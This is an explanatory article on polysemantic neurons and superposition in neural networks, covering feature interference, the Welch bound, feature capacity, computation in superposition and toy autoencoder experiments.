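# Polysemantic neurons and feature interference: does freeing up dimensions reduce it?

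## Features, neurons and interference

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron, labelled 4e:55, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation, a method that adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, revealed no overlooked visual property common to all three. It produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Other neurons in the same network are monosemantic, which means they respond to one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle.

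Polysemantic neurons make it harder to understand how a network computes its answers. The natural method is to work out what each neuron detects, then read the weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) as steps of an algorithm. But if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the link between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

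Olah and colleagues found a clue to the origin of polysemantic neurons in how InceptionV1 represents cars. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network therefore mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated cars from other things. Olah and colleagues suggested that this frees a neuron for something else, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. They called this superposition. The idea caught on, although one circuit in one network is weak evidence for a general account.

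Superposition now has a more exact meaning, which is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which they can still be read. Because of the overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, and this false signal is called interference. On this account, interference comes from having too few dimensions for the features, which suggests that giving them more dimensions would reduce it. Whether this works depends on whether one measures overlap between feature directions, the number of polysemantic neurons, accuracy on ordinary inputs or resistance to attack, since a change that improves one of these can leave another unchanged.

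### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs one number, and the layer's width, m, is how many neurons it has. For each input, the layer produces a list of m numbers, the activation vector h, which is a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Write d for the number of features that the layer has to carry, and f₁, f₂ and so on for their values on a given input, with 0 for a feature that is absent. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector w in activation space along which the layer stores it. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

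h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … (one term for each of the d features)

If a sentence's only features are that it is in French and mentions a dog, h is the French direction plus the dog direction.

This picture rests on assumptions about what features are and how networks represent them. No definition of "feature" satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. It is also a hypothesis that features lie along straight directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a useful approximation. Adding a direction to a network's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way, but researchers have also found representations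 that no single direction captures. Experimenters choose the features in small artificial networks and can look up their directions in the weights, whereas they have to estimate them first in a trained language model.

In the formula, a feature's direction can point anywhere, but the activation function can make it more likely to line up with the axis of a single neuron. An activation function is a simple non-linear step that many layers apply to their outputs. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions, which somewhat favors putting features on those axes during training. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Some parts of a network don't have one. For example, in a transformer,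 the design behind current language models, the layers pass along a running total on which no such function acts, so its axes are arbitrary. Asking whether one of those axes is polysemantic makes little sense, though the features stored there can still overlap.

### Signal and interference

To read a feature back, a later layer can take the dot product of h with the feature's direction: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For directions of length 1, the dot product of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reading of feature i then splits into two parts:

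wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over every other feature j

The first part is the signal. The second is the interference, which is the sum of all the other features' values, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart have a dot product of 0.5. If the second feature is present with value 1 and the first is absent, the reading of the first should be 0 but is 0.5.

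Interference occurs only when two features' directions overlap and the overlapping feature is present in the input. The overlap is fixed once training ends. Interference also depends on how a later layer reads the feature, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. With only two features in two dimensions, a later layer can avoid the false 0.5 by reading along a direction at right angles to w₂ instead of along w₁. When there are more features than dimensions (d > m), no set of reading directions avoids interference for all the features at once, because different combinations of feature values produce exactly the same h.

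Even so, each overlap can be small. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A wide layer can therefore hold far more features than neurons, with little interference between any two features. The interference becomes serious when many features are present at once.

### A mixed neuron with no interference

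Neurons can be polysemantic without features being in superposition, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, in a layer with two neurons and two features, both neurons can respond to both features even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

If the first feature lies along the axis of neuron 1, in the direction (1, 0), and the second along the axis of neuron 2, in the direction (0, 1), both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, though neuron 1 responds negatively to the second, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the rotation loses no information. The dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. When both features are present, the activation vector is (0, 1.41), and reading it along the first direction gives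 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, the correct value for the first feature, with no contribution from the second.

Rotation is one of several possible causes of polysemantic neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list it alongside superposition and noise during training. Such noise, for example from randomly switching off neurons, can lead a network to store one feature redundantly across several neurons. Random initial weights can also make neurons polysemantic, even in networks with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Barez and colleagues write that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that the presence of polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

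Rotated features do not overlap, so adding neurons to their layer cannot reduce interference between them. Realigning the features with the neuron axes would make each neuron respond to a single feature, but it would not free any dimensions. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of interference, and the count itself can also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and others in which the inputs that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a trained neuron. Neuron 4e:55's responses to cats and cars are not enough to determine which cause made it polysemantic.

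### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible example shows why a network would learn features that interfere. Suppose a layer has one dimension and has to carry two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It stores the first along +1 and the second along −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Suppose also that each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other.

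| Input | Probability | h | Reading of first feature | Reading of second feature | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both present | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The output is exactly right in three of the four cases. When both features are present, +1 and −1 cancel, and the layer produces the same 0 as for an empty input. No later processing can distinguish those two inputs, so both features are lost. The average error from sharing is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

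The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and drop the second, reading it as absent every time. That errs whenever the second feature occurs, at an average cost of 0.05, ten times as much. (One could do slightly better by always guessing the second feature's average value, 0.05, but this only brings the cost down to 0.0475.)

If each feature is active with probability p, dropping a feature gives an expected error of p and sharing gives 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The advantage grows as features become rarer, and at 1% sharing gives one-fiftieth of the error. This is because a dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, while a shared one causes an error only when its partner also occurs, which seldom happens if both are rare. The theory therefore relies heavily on feature sparsity, the term for how rarely a feature is active. Features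 for French text or for dogs are sparse, for example, because most sentences are not in French and most photographs contain no dog.

The gain also depends on the ReLU. Without it, the second feature would read −1 when the first appeared alone, and interference would occur whenever either feature appeared by itself. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of this layer captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The remaining error totals 0.0475, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its average, so sharing brings no gain under a purely linear reading.

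The result also depends on the two features occurring independently. Sharing a dimension would cause no loss if they never occurred together, but if they always did, they would cancel every time and the loss would be 0.10, twice that of dropping one. Features that share a dimension therefore need to be rare and also seldom occur together, as is mostly true of cars and dogs. Small networks trained on artificial data learn the same +1 and −1 arrangement without anyone building it in.

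### Feature capacity

It helps to have a number for how much a feature has to share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i, the share of a dimension that it has to itself, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all d features, including feature i. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". If a feature stands at right angles to all the others, its own term is the only one left in the denominator and its capacity is 1. Every overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature that the layer does not store at all has capacity 0 by convention.

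For the pair stored as +1 and −1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a capacity of ½, which fits the intuition that the two features split one dimension. For the pair rotated by 45 degrees, each feature has a capacity of 1, even though both neurons are polysemantic. Scherlis and colleagues also prove that the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. If a layer has twice as many features as dimensions, their average capacity is therefore at most ½.

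Capacity depends only on the directions of the features. In the two-feature example, it stays at ½ whether the features occur 5% or 50% of the time, while the loss from sharing rises from 0.005 to 0.5. Two networks with identical overlap can therefore differ greatly in accuracy, depending on how often the features occur in their inputs.

### Attacks, and three ways to make room

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network err. Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, so the interference in any one reading usually stays small enough for the network to filter out. An attacker can look for a change that slightly alters many overlapping features at once, so that their effects on the same reading add up and change the output. Elhage and colleagues proposed this link between superposition and adversarial examples, but were unsure how far it goes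 in practice because there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, has to be measured separately.

Researchers have tried to relieve the crowding in three ways. The most direct is to add dimensions, which raises m while d stays the same. In the example above, a second dimension would let each feature have its own axis, raise both capacities from ½ to 1 and remove the error. In a real network, however, a wider layer normally has more weights as well, so an improvement may come from the extra weights rather than the extra dimensions. Training may also fill the new dimensions with features that the narrower layer had left out.

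A network can also represent fewer features, which lowers d. Dropping one of the pair raises the other's capacity to 1 and ends the interference, but it increases the loss from 0.005 to 0.05, so reducing overlap also reduces accuracy. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples to learn to resist them, might unintentionally reduce the number of features in this way.

The remaining option is to spread the same weights over more neurons. The experimenter splits each neuron into several and divides its connections among them, so the layer becomes wider while the number of non-zero weights stays the same. Extra weights therefore cannot explain any improvement, which makes this the cleanest test of whether added dimensions alone reduce interference.

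## How much width it takes to remove interference

Geometry sets a minimum on the overlap among d feature directions in a layer of width m. Per feature, this minimum depends only on the ratio of d to m. It therefore limits how much adding dimensions or removing features can reduce interference, regardless of training.

### The least possible overlap

We can measure the overlap between two directions of length 1 by their squared dot product, which treats pointing the same way and pointing opposite ways as equally bad. We write d such directions as the columns of a table with m rows, one for each neuron. Each direction has length 1, so the squares of the entries in its column add up to 1, and the squares in the whole table add up to d. Adding the squares along each row instead gives one number per neuron, s₁ to sₘ, and these m numbers also add up to d.

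Now take the dot product of every column with every column, including itself, and add up the squares. Multiplying everything out and regrouping the terms shows that the rows give the same total:

sum of (column · column)² over all pairs of columns = sum of (row · row)² over all pairs of rows

On the right-hand side, pairing each row with itself contributes s₁² + … + sₘ², and the other terms cannot be negative. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals d/m. The total is therefore at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m.

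The left-hand side still includes each direction's dot product with itself, which is 1 and is not overlap. Subtracting these d ones leaves

total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

or, divided among the d features, an average of d/m − 1 each.

The two features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension each have a squared overlap of 1 with the other, which matches the formula's 2/1 − 1 = 1. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have dot products of −½, so each has a total squared overlap of ¼ + ¼ = ½ with the other two, which matches 3/2 − 1 = ½. Both arrangements therefore have the least interference possible. When the features share this minimum equally, each has a capacity of m/d.

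L. R. Welch published a more general form of this bound in 1974, for use with signals that share a communications channel. In *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009) give a geometric proof and show that directions reach the minimum only if they form a tight frame, which means that the rows of the table above are equally long and at right angles to each other. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states that if d = m, the only such arrangement is a set of mutually perpendicular directions.

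### A thousand features at different widths

| Features (d) | Width (m) | Least squared overlap per feature (d/m − 1) | Typical overlap of two features at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 9 | 0.067 |

The first dimensions added to a crowded layer help most. Going from 100 to 200 dimensions lowers the least possible overlap per feature by 5, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds five times as many dimensions and lowers it by 1. In the last row, the number of features has doubled along with the width, and the minimum is back at 9. Widening a layer therefore lowers this minimum only if the number of features grows more slowly than the width. An experimenter can hold the number of features, d, fixed in an artificial task, but training determines that number in a network that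 learns from photographs or text.

The last column divides a feature's total evenly among the d − 1 other features and takes the square root, which gives √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than this typical one, so at least one pair must overlap by at least this much. This is the usual form of the Welch bound. The value falls from 0.095 in the first row to 0.067 in the last because the same total is spread over twice as many other features.

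A layer can also have more overlap than the minimum. At width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. With 1,000 random directions at width 100, each feature's squared overlaps with the others therefore total about 10, close to the minimum of 9. At width 1,000 the total is still about 1, although 0 is possible. Having enough dimensions removes the overlap only if training also arranges the features to use them.

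A later layer can compensate for some of this interference by reading along directions that differ from those storing the features. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove that the same minimum applies to any linear reading that returns each feature at full strength. With the best such reading, seven sets of random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, so being close to it is not evidence that a network has learned an efficient arrangement.

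### From overlap to error

A feature interferes with other readings only when it is active, so total overlap is a poor measure of the harm done. Suppose a layer of width m holds d features, and each is active with probability p, independently of the others, with a value of +1 or −1 at equal chance. If total overlap is at its minimum, the average squared interference in a reading is p × (d/m − 1). With 1,000 features, a width of 100 and p = 1%, this is 0.09, so the typical interference is 0.3, compared with a signal of 1. The typical interference falls to 0.2 at width 200 and 0.1 at width 500. If all 1,000 features were active at once, it would be 3 at width 100, or three times the signal.

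This also qualifies the last row of the table. If each of the 2,000 features is active 1% of the time, an input contains 20 active features on average instead of 10, and the interference stays at 0.3. But if the new features are finer distinctions that each apply less often, an input may still contain only 10 active features, and the interference then falls to about 0.21. A wider layer with proportionally more features can therefore have less interference if its inputs do not activate more features at once.

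Interference also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues consider the three directions at 120 degrees, with feature values that cannot be negative. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the result is exact despite the overlap. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel completely, as the +1 and −1 pair did.

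### Reading with a fixed linear map

The width needed depends on which inputs the network must handle and how a later layer reads the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider inputs with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. A later layer reads each feature by taking a dot product with a fixed direction for that feature, and every reading must be within ε of the true value on every such input.

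If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features shift a reading by less than ε, even when all their effects add up. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√m, where m is the width, so halving them takes four times the width. The required width therefore grows with the square of k. By the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, suitable directions exist once m exceeds about 4k² ln(d)/ε².

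For a million features with 10 active and a tolerance of ½, which is enough to tell a present feature from an absent one, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. A billion features would need only about 33,000, but having 20 active features instead of 10 would raise the figure for a million features to 88,000. The formula isn't useful for small layers. With 1,000 features and more than three active, it gives more than 1,000 dimensions, which is already enough for each feature to have its own.

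Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can work with much less width. When k is small compared with d, the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k). In a narrower layer, at least one feature's reading picks up a sizeable disturbance from each of 2k or more other features. At least k of those disturbances have the same sign, so an input with only k such features active pushes the reading past the tolerance. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reading does not remove the limit.

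This lower bound concerns the worst input, and most inputs need much less width. When the disturbances from k active features have random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum grows as √k instead of k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for random directions and any one set of k active features, a width of about 2k ln(2d/δ)/ε² keeps every reading within a tolerance of ε, with a failure probability of at most δ. For a million features (d), 10 of them active, a tolerance of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this width is about 1,500 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every input.

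Because of this difference, a layer with 1,500 dimensions could read nearly all ordinary inputs correctly and still fail on one chosen by an attacker. It is less clear how easily an attacker could produce such an input, since attackers change pixels or words and cannot switch features on at will.

Garg and colleagues also show that stored features can overlap heavily without interfering. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, add the same long vector to every direction used for storage, and add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every direction used for reading. The stored features then all point in almost the same direction, but linear readings remain accurate because interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another feature's storage direction. The method requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have lengths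 close to 1, accurate reading again forces the features to be nearly perpendicular. Even so, a large measured overlap between feature directions does not by itself show that a network has interference.

### Reading by search

A decoder can need far less width, even on the worst inputs, if it uses the fact that few features are active. This is the idea behind compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Many lists of feature values could have produced the same activation vector h, and the decoder searches for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Garg and colleagues compare their bound with 2006 results by Candès, Donoho and others, which show that, given suitable directions, a width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough to recover exactly every input with at most k active features. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width needed, whereas it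 almost quadruples the width needed for a fixed linear reading.

However, the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, while one layer of a network only applies a linear map and a simple non-linear function. Elhage and colleagues point out that compressed sensing is in principle much more powerful than their small networks, so its limits also bound how much superposition those networks can have. If a share p of the features is active at a time, then k = pd, and the width that the decoder needs is proportional to pd log(1/p). The maximum number of features of a given rarity that a layer can store and recover is therefore proportional to its width. This maximum is higher for rarer features, but at any given rarity, a network that always filled its layers to the limit would have the same ratio of features to dimensions at every width.

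### Computing takes more than storing

The discussion so far covers only how a layer stores features for later use. A network must also compute new features from old ones, such as "mentions a dog in French" from "mentions a dog" and "is in French". Theorists study this with the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing d new features takes at least on the order of √(d log d) neurons, whereas storing them takes only on the order of log d if few are active at once. They derive the lower bound by counting the different tasks a network can be set to perform. Suppose a network has to reorder d features, and changing only its weights can make it produce any order. There are d! orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold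 at least log₂(d!) bits, which is roughly d log₂ d. A layer that connects m neurons to m neurons has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must grow at least as fast as √(d log d). The same reasoning applies to lists of ANDs, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that err on some inputs.

As the number of features grows, the width needed to compute with them rises much faster than the width needed to store them. For a million features, the computing bound of log₂(d!) is about 18.5 million bits, which a single layer with 8 bits per weight could hold at a width of about 1,500. That happens to match Vompa's figure for storing a million features with 10 active. For a billion features, storage needs about 2,100 dimensions, while the computing bound rises to about 60,000 neurons.

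The bound is on weights, and it limits the number of neurons only because a wider layer normally has more weights. Splitting neurons without adding weights would therefore do little to raise this limit, and any increase would come from the information in the choice of which connections to keep. Splitting could still give the existing features more space.

Adler and Shavit show that networks close to the limit exist in theory. They construct one with on the order of √d × log d neurons that computes any chosen list of d ANDs without error, provided that at most two inputs are active. For inputs that each feed into few outputs, they assign every output a random group of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that group. A bias of −1 keeps a neuron inactive when only one of its inputs is active. The groups overlap, which causes interference, but averaging over each group and discarding small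 values removes it.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a given pair, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both inputs. Even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows only roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, although the number of pairs grows quadratically. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's bound because the tasks differ. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't need to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

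In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave every pair of features its own output unit and examined how wide the stored vector must be for these units to read all the ANDs correctly. For random directions and a very large number of features, of which few are active, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k ln d, depending on how they set the units' biases and define success. This is the same kind of growth as for storage, but keeping the vector this narrow requires many more output units, about 500,000 for 1,000 features.

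Adler and Shavit's result implies that a layer of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features of the kind they study, so doubling the width raises this limit almost fourfold. If a network reached the limit, the number of features d would grow faster than m, and the least possible overlap per feature, d/m − 1, would rise as the layer became wider.

### What training does with the room

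None of these results predicts what a trained network will do. Most assume that features are either present or absent, or have bounded values, with a strict limit on how many are active. Hänni and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a large share of the features in real networks is sparse. Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, so a network that performs only one task may need fewer neurons. The size of their construction also grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

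The constructions prove that certain weights exist, but not that training would find them. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the outcome depended on how training penalised errors. The task was to compute a simple function of each of 100 features with 50 neurons. Networks trained on the squared error computed half of the features perfectly and the rest not at all. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, computed all 100 about equally well. The 50 features in the first kind of network fit into 50 dimensions with no overlap, while the minimum overlap for the 100 features in the second kind is 1 per feature.

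## A small autoencoder that packs features into shared dimensions

Features can fit into a narrow layer in many geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues studied which arrangements training produces by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into fewer dimensions. They created the features themselves, so they knew which features each input contained.

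### The network and its data

The input is a list of d feature values. Each value is 0 with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The network stores the values in m dimensions as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then reads each feature back along the same direction that stores it:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The bias bᵢ is a learned constant. A negative bias cuts off weak readings, while a positive one lets the network output a feature's average value without storing the feature at all. Training adjusts the biases and the directions, including their lengths, to minimise

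loss = average over inputs of v₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + v₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + … (one term for each of the d features)

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how heavily its errors count. It represents how useful the feature is to a real network. For example, floppy ears matter a lot to a network that tells dog breeds apart, while other features hardly matter.

The experimenters varied how rarely the features are active and how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next. In an early experiment, they used 20 features and 5 dimensions and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. After training, a feature's direction has a length near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if the network has dropped it.

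### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

When every feature was active on every input, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by placing some of them in opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 pair. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

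The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, and with slightly simplified data, it behaves like

sum of vᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² over all features + sum of vⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the error from interference. In this linear network, storing more features than dimensions never lowers their total. A ReLU removes part of the second sum, because only positive overlaps cause error when a single feature is active.

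A feature can move abruptly from one fate to another. Elhage and colleagues isolated this with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. A short calculation gives the approximate boundary. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance v, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average costs v(p/3 − p²/4). Storing the two as +1 and −1 costs nothing unless both are active, in which case each reading falls short by the smaller of the two values. That comes to (1 + v)p²/6 on average. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

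p < 4v/(2 + 5v)

Two equally important features should share the dimension if they are active less than about 57% of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, the limit drops to 16%. The loss changes continuously at the boundary, but in the best arrangement the length of the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1. Networks trained across the whole range showed the same kind of jump.

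In two dimensions, five equal features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When one of them became rarer, its neighbours gradually moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched abruptly to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the experimenters ran it many times and kept the best result. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another rather than switching abruptly.

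### What the ReLU can and cannot remove

With the three directions at 120 degrees, the ReLU helps less as more features become active, because each active feature subtracts half its value from the readings of the other two.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
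| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

With two active features, the ReLU still sets the absent third one to zero, but the active features reduce each other's outputs and the ReLU cannot undo that. A weak feature's output can fall to zero when a strong one is active. Shi and colleagues point out that when all three are equally active, no decoder could distinguish the input from an empty one. Such inputs are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, all three occur together once in 8,000 inputs.

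A pentagon is harder to read because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive dot product of 0.31. A single active feature with value 1 therefore gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31, which passes through the ReLU. A negative bias can remove these false readings, but it also weakens the true signal, so the network lengthens the directions to compensate. Cancelling the false readings completely would take a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of about −0.45. A feature with value 1 would then be read correctly, but one with value 0.5 would be read as only 0.28. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias as a compromise.

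### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see which arrangements training tends to produce, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions, then divided 30 by that total to get the dimensions per feature. (*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that this measure was meant for equally important features, not as a general measure of superposition.) As the features became rarer, the result stayed at ½ over a wide range instead of falling steadily, because the network kept storing features in pairs with opposite directions.

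Individual features also clustered at a few particular capacities, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dot products | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | several values | ⅜ |

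The dot products between features determine their capacities. In the pentagon, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares of these four values add up to 1.5, so the feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5) = ⅖. For every shape in the table, the capacity equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, which is the highest possible average.

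A large network contains many such shapes, each in its own set of dimensions, at right angles to the others. Features interfere only within their own shape, so an active feature disturbs one or a few others instead of hundreds. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any layer whose capacities add up to its full width must consist of separate blocks like these. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models come close to this limit, and argues that training is stable once it reaches such an arrangement.

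Opposite pairs probably dominate because they fit in the most features while still letting the ReLU remove every false reading. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive dot products with one another, and m opposite pairs reach that number. With more features, some false readings remain, as in the pentagon.

### Where an extra dimension goes

Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width doubles the number of features the network learns, as long as features far outnumber dimensions. In the range where pairs dominate, 30 dimensions hold about 60 of the 400 features. With 60 dimensions, the network would store about 120, each still with a capacity of ½. The wider network reproduces its input more accurately because it drops fewer features, but the overlap per stored feature stays the same.

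This can only continue until every feature is stored. If the network kept storing two features per dimension, all 400 would fit at a width of 200, and any further dimensions would have to go towards separating them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes two cases for this autoencoder: partial representation, in which the network leaves out some features while others overlap, and full representation, in which it stores them all. A replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found 16 or 17 stored features in 5 dimensions and between 41 and 46 in 20 dimensions. The capacities added up to the full width in both cases, so the average capacity was about 0.3 in the narrow network and 0.45 in the wide one. The wide network stored more features and also gave each of them more space on average.

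When features differ in importance, a new dimension helps some more than others. Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a related network should allocate capacity, the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. Capacity should go wherever a little more of it reduces the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature has a dimension to itself if, even at full capacity, its marginal benefit is still above that shared level. The network drops a feature if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

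Their network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of d independent features using m neurons that each square their input. Its loss is

(k − 1) × sum of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² over all features + 2 × sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs

The first sum penalises features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalises interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which is the average fourth power of a feature after it is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It measures how much of the features' variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and then takes a random value between two equal and opposite limits, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so rare features have high kurtosis. As k grows, the penalty for neglecting a feature increases relative to the penalty for interference, which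 favours sharing dimensions.

The best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(k − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

where λ is whatever number makes the capacities add up to m. This holds for k above 3. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the features never need to share: the m most important ones get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest. For features of the kind just described, the threshold lies at p = 60%.

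Six features with importances 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 illustrate the rule. If each is active about 9% of the time, k is 21, and the formula gives these capacities:

| Importance | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
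| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

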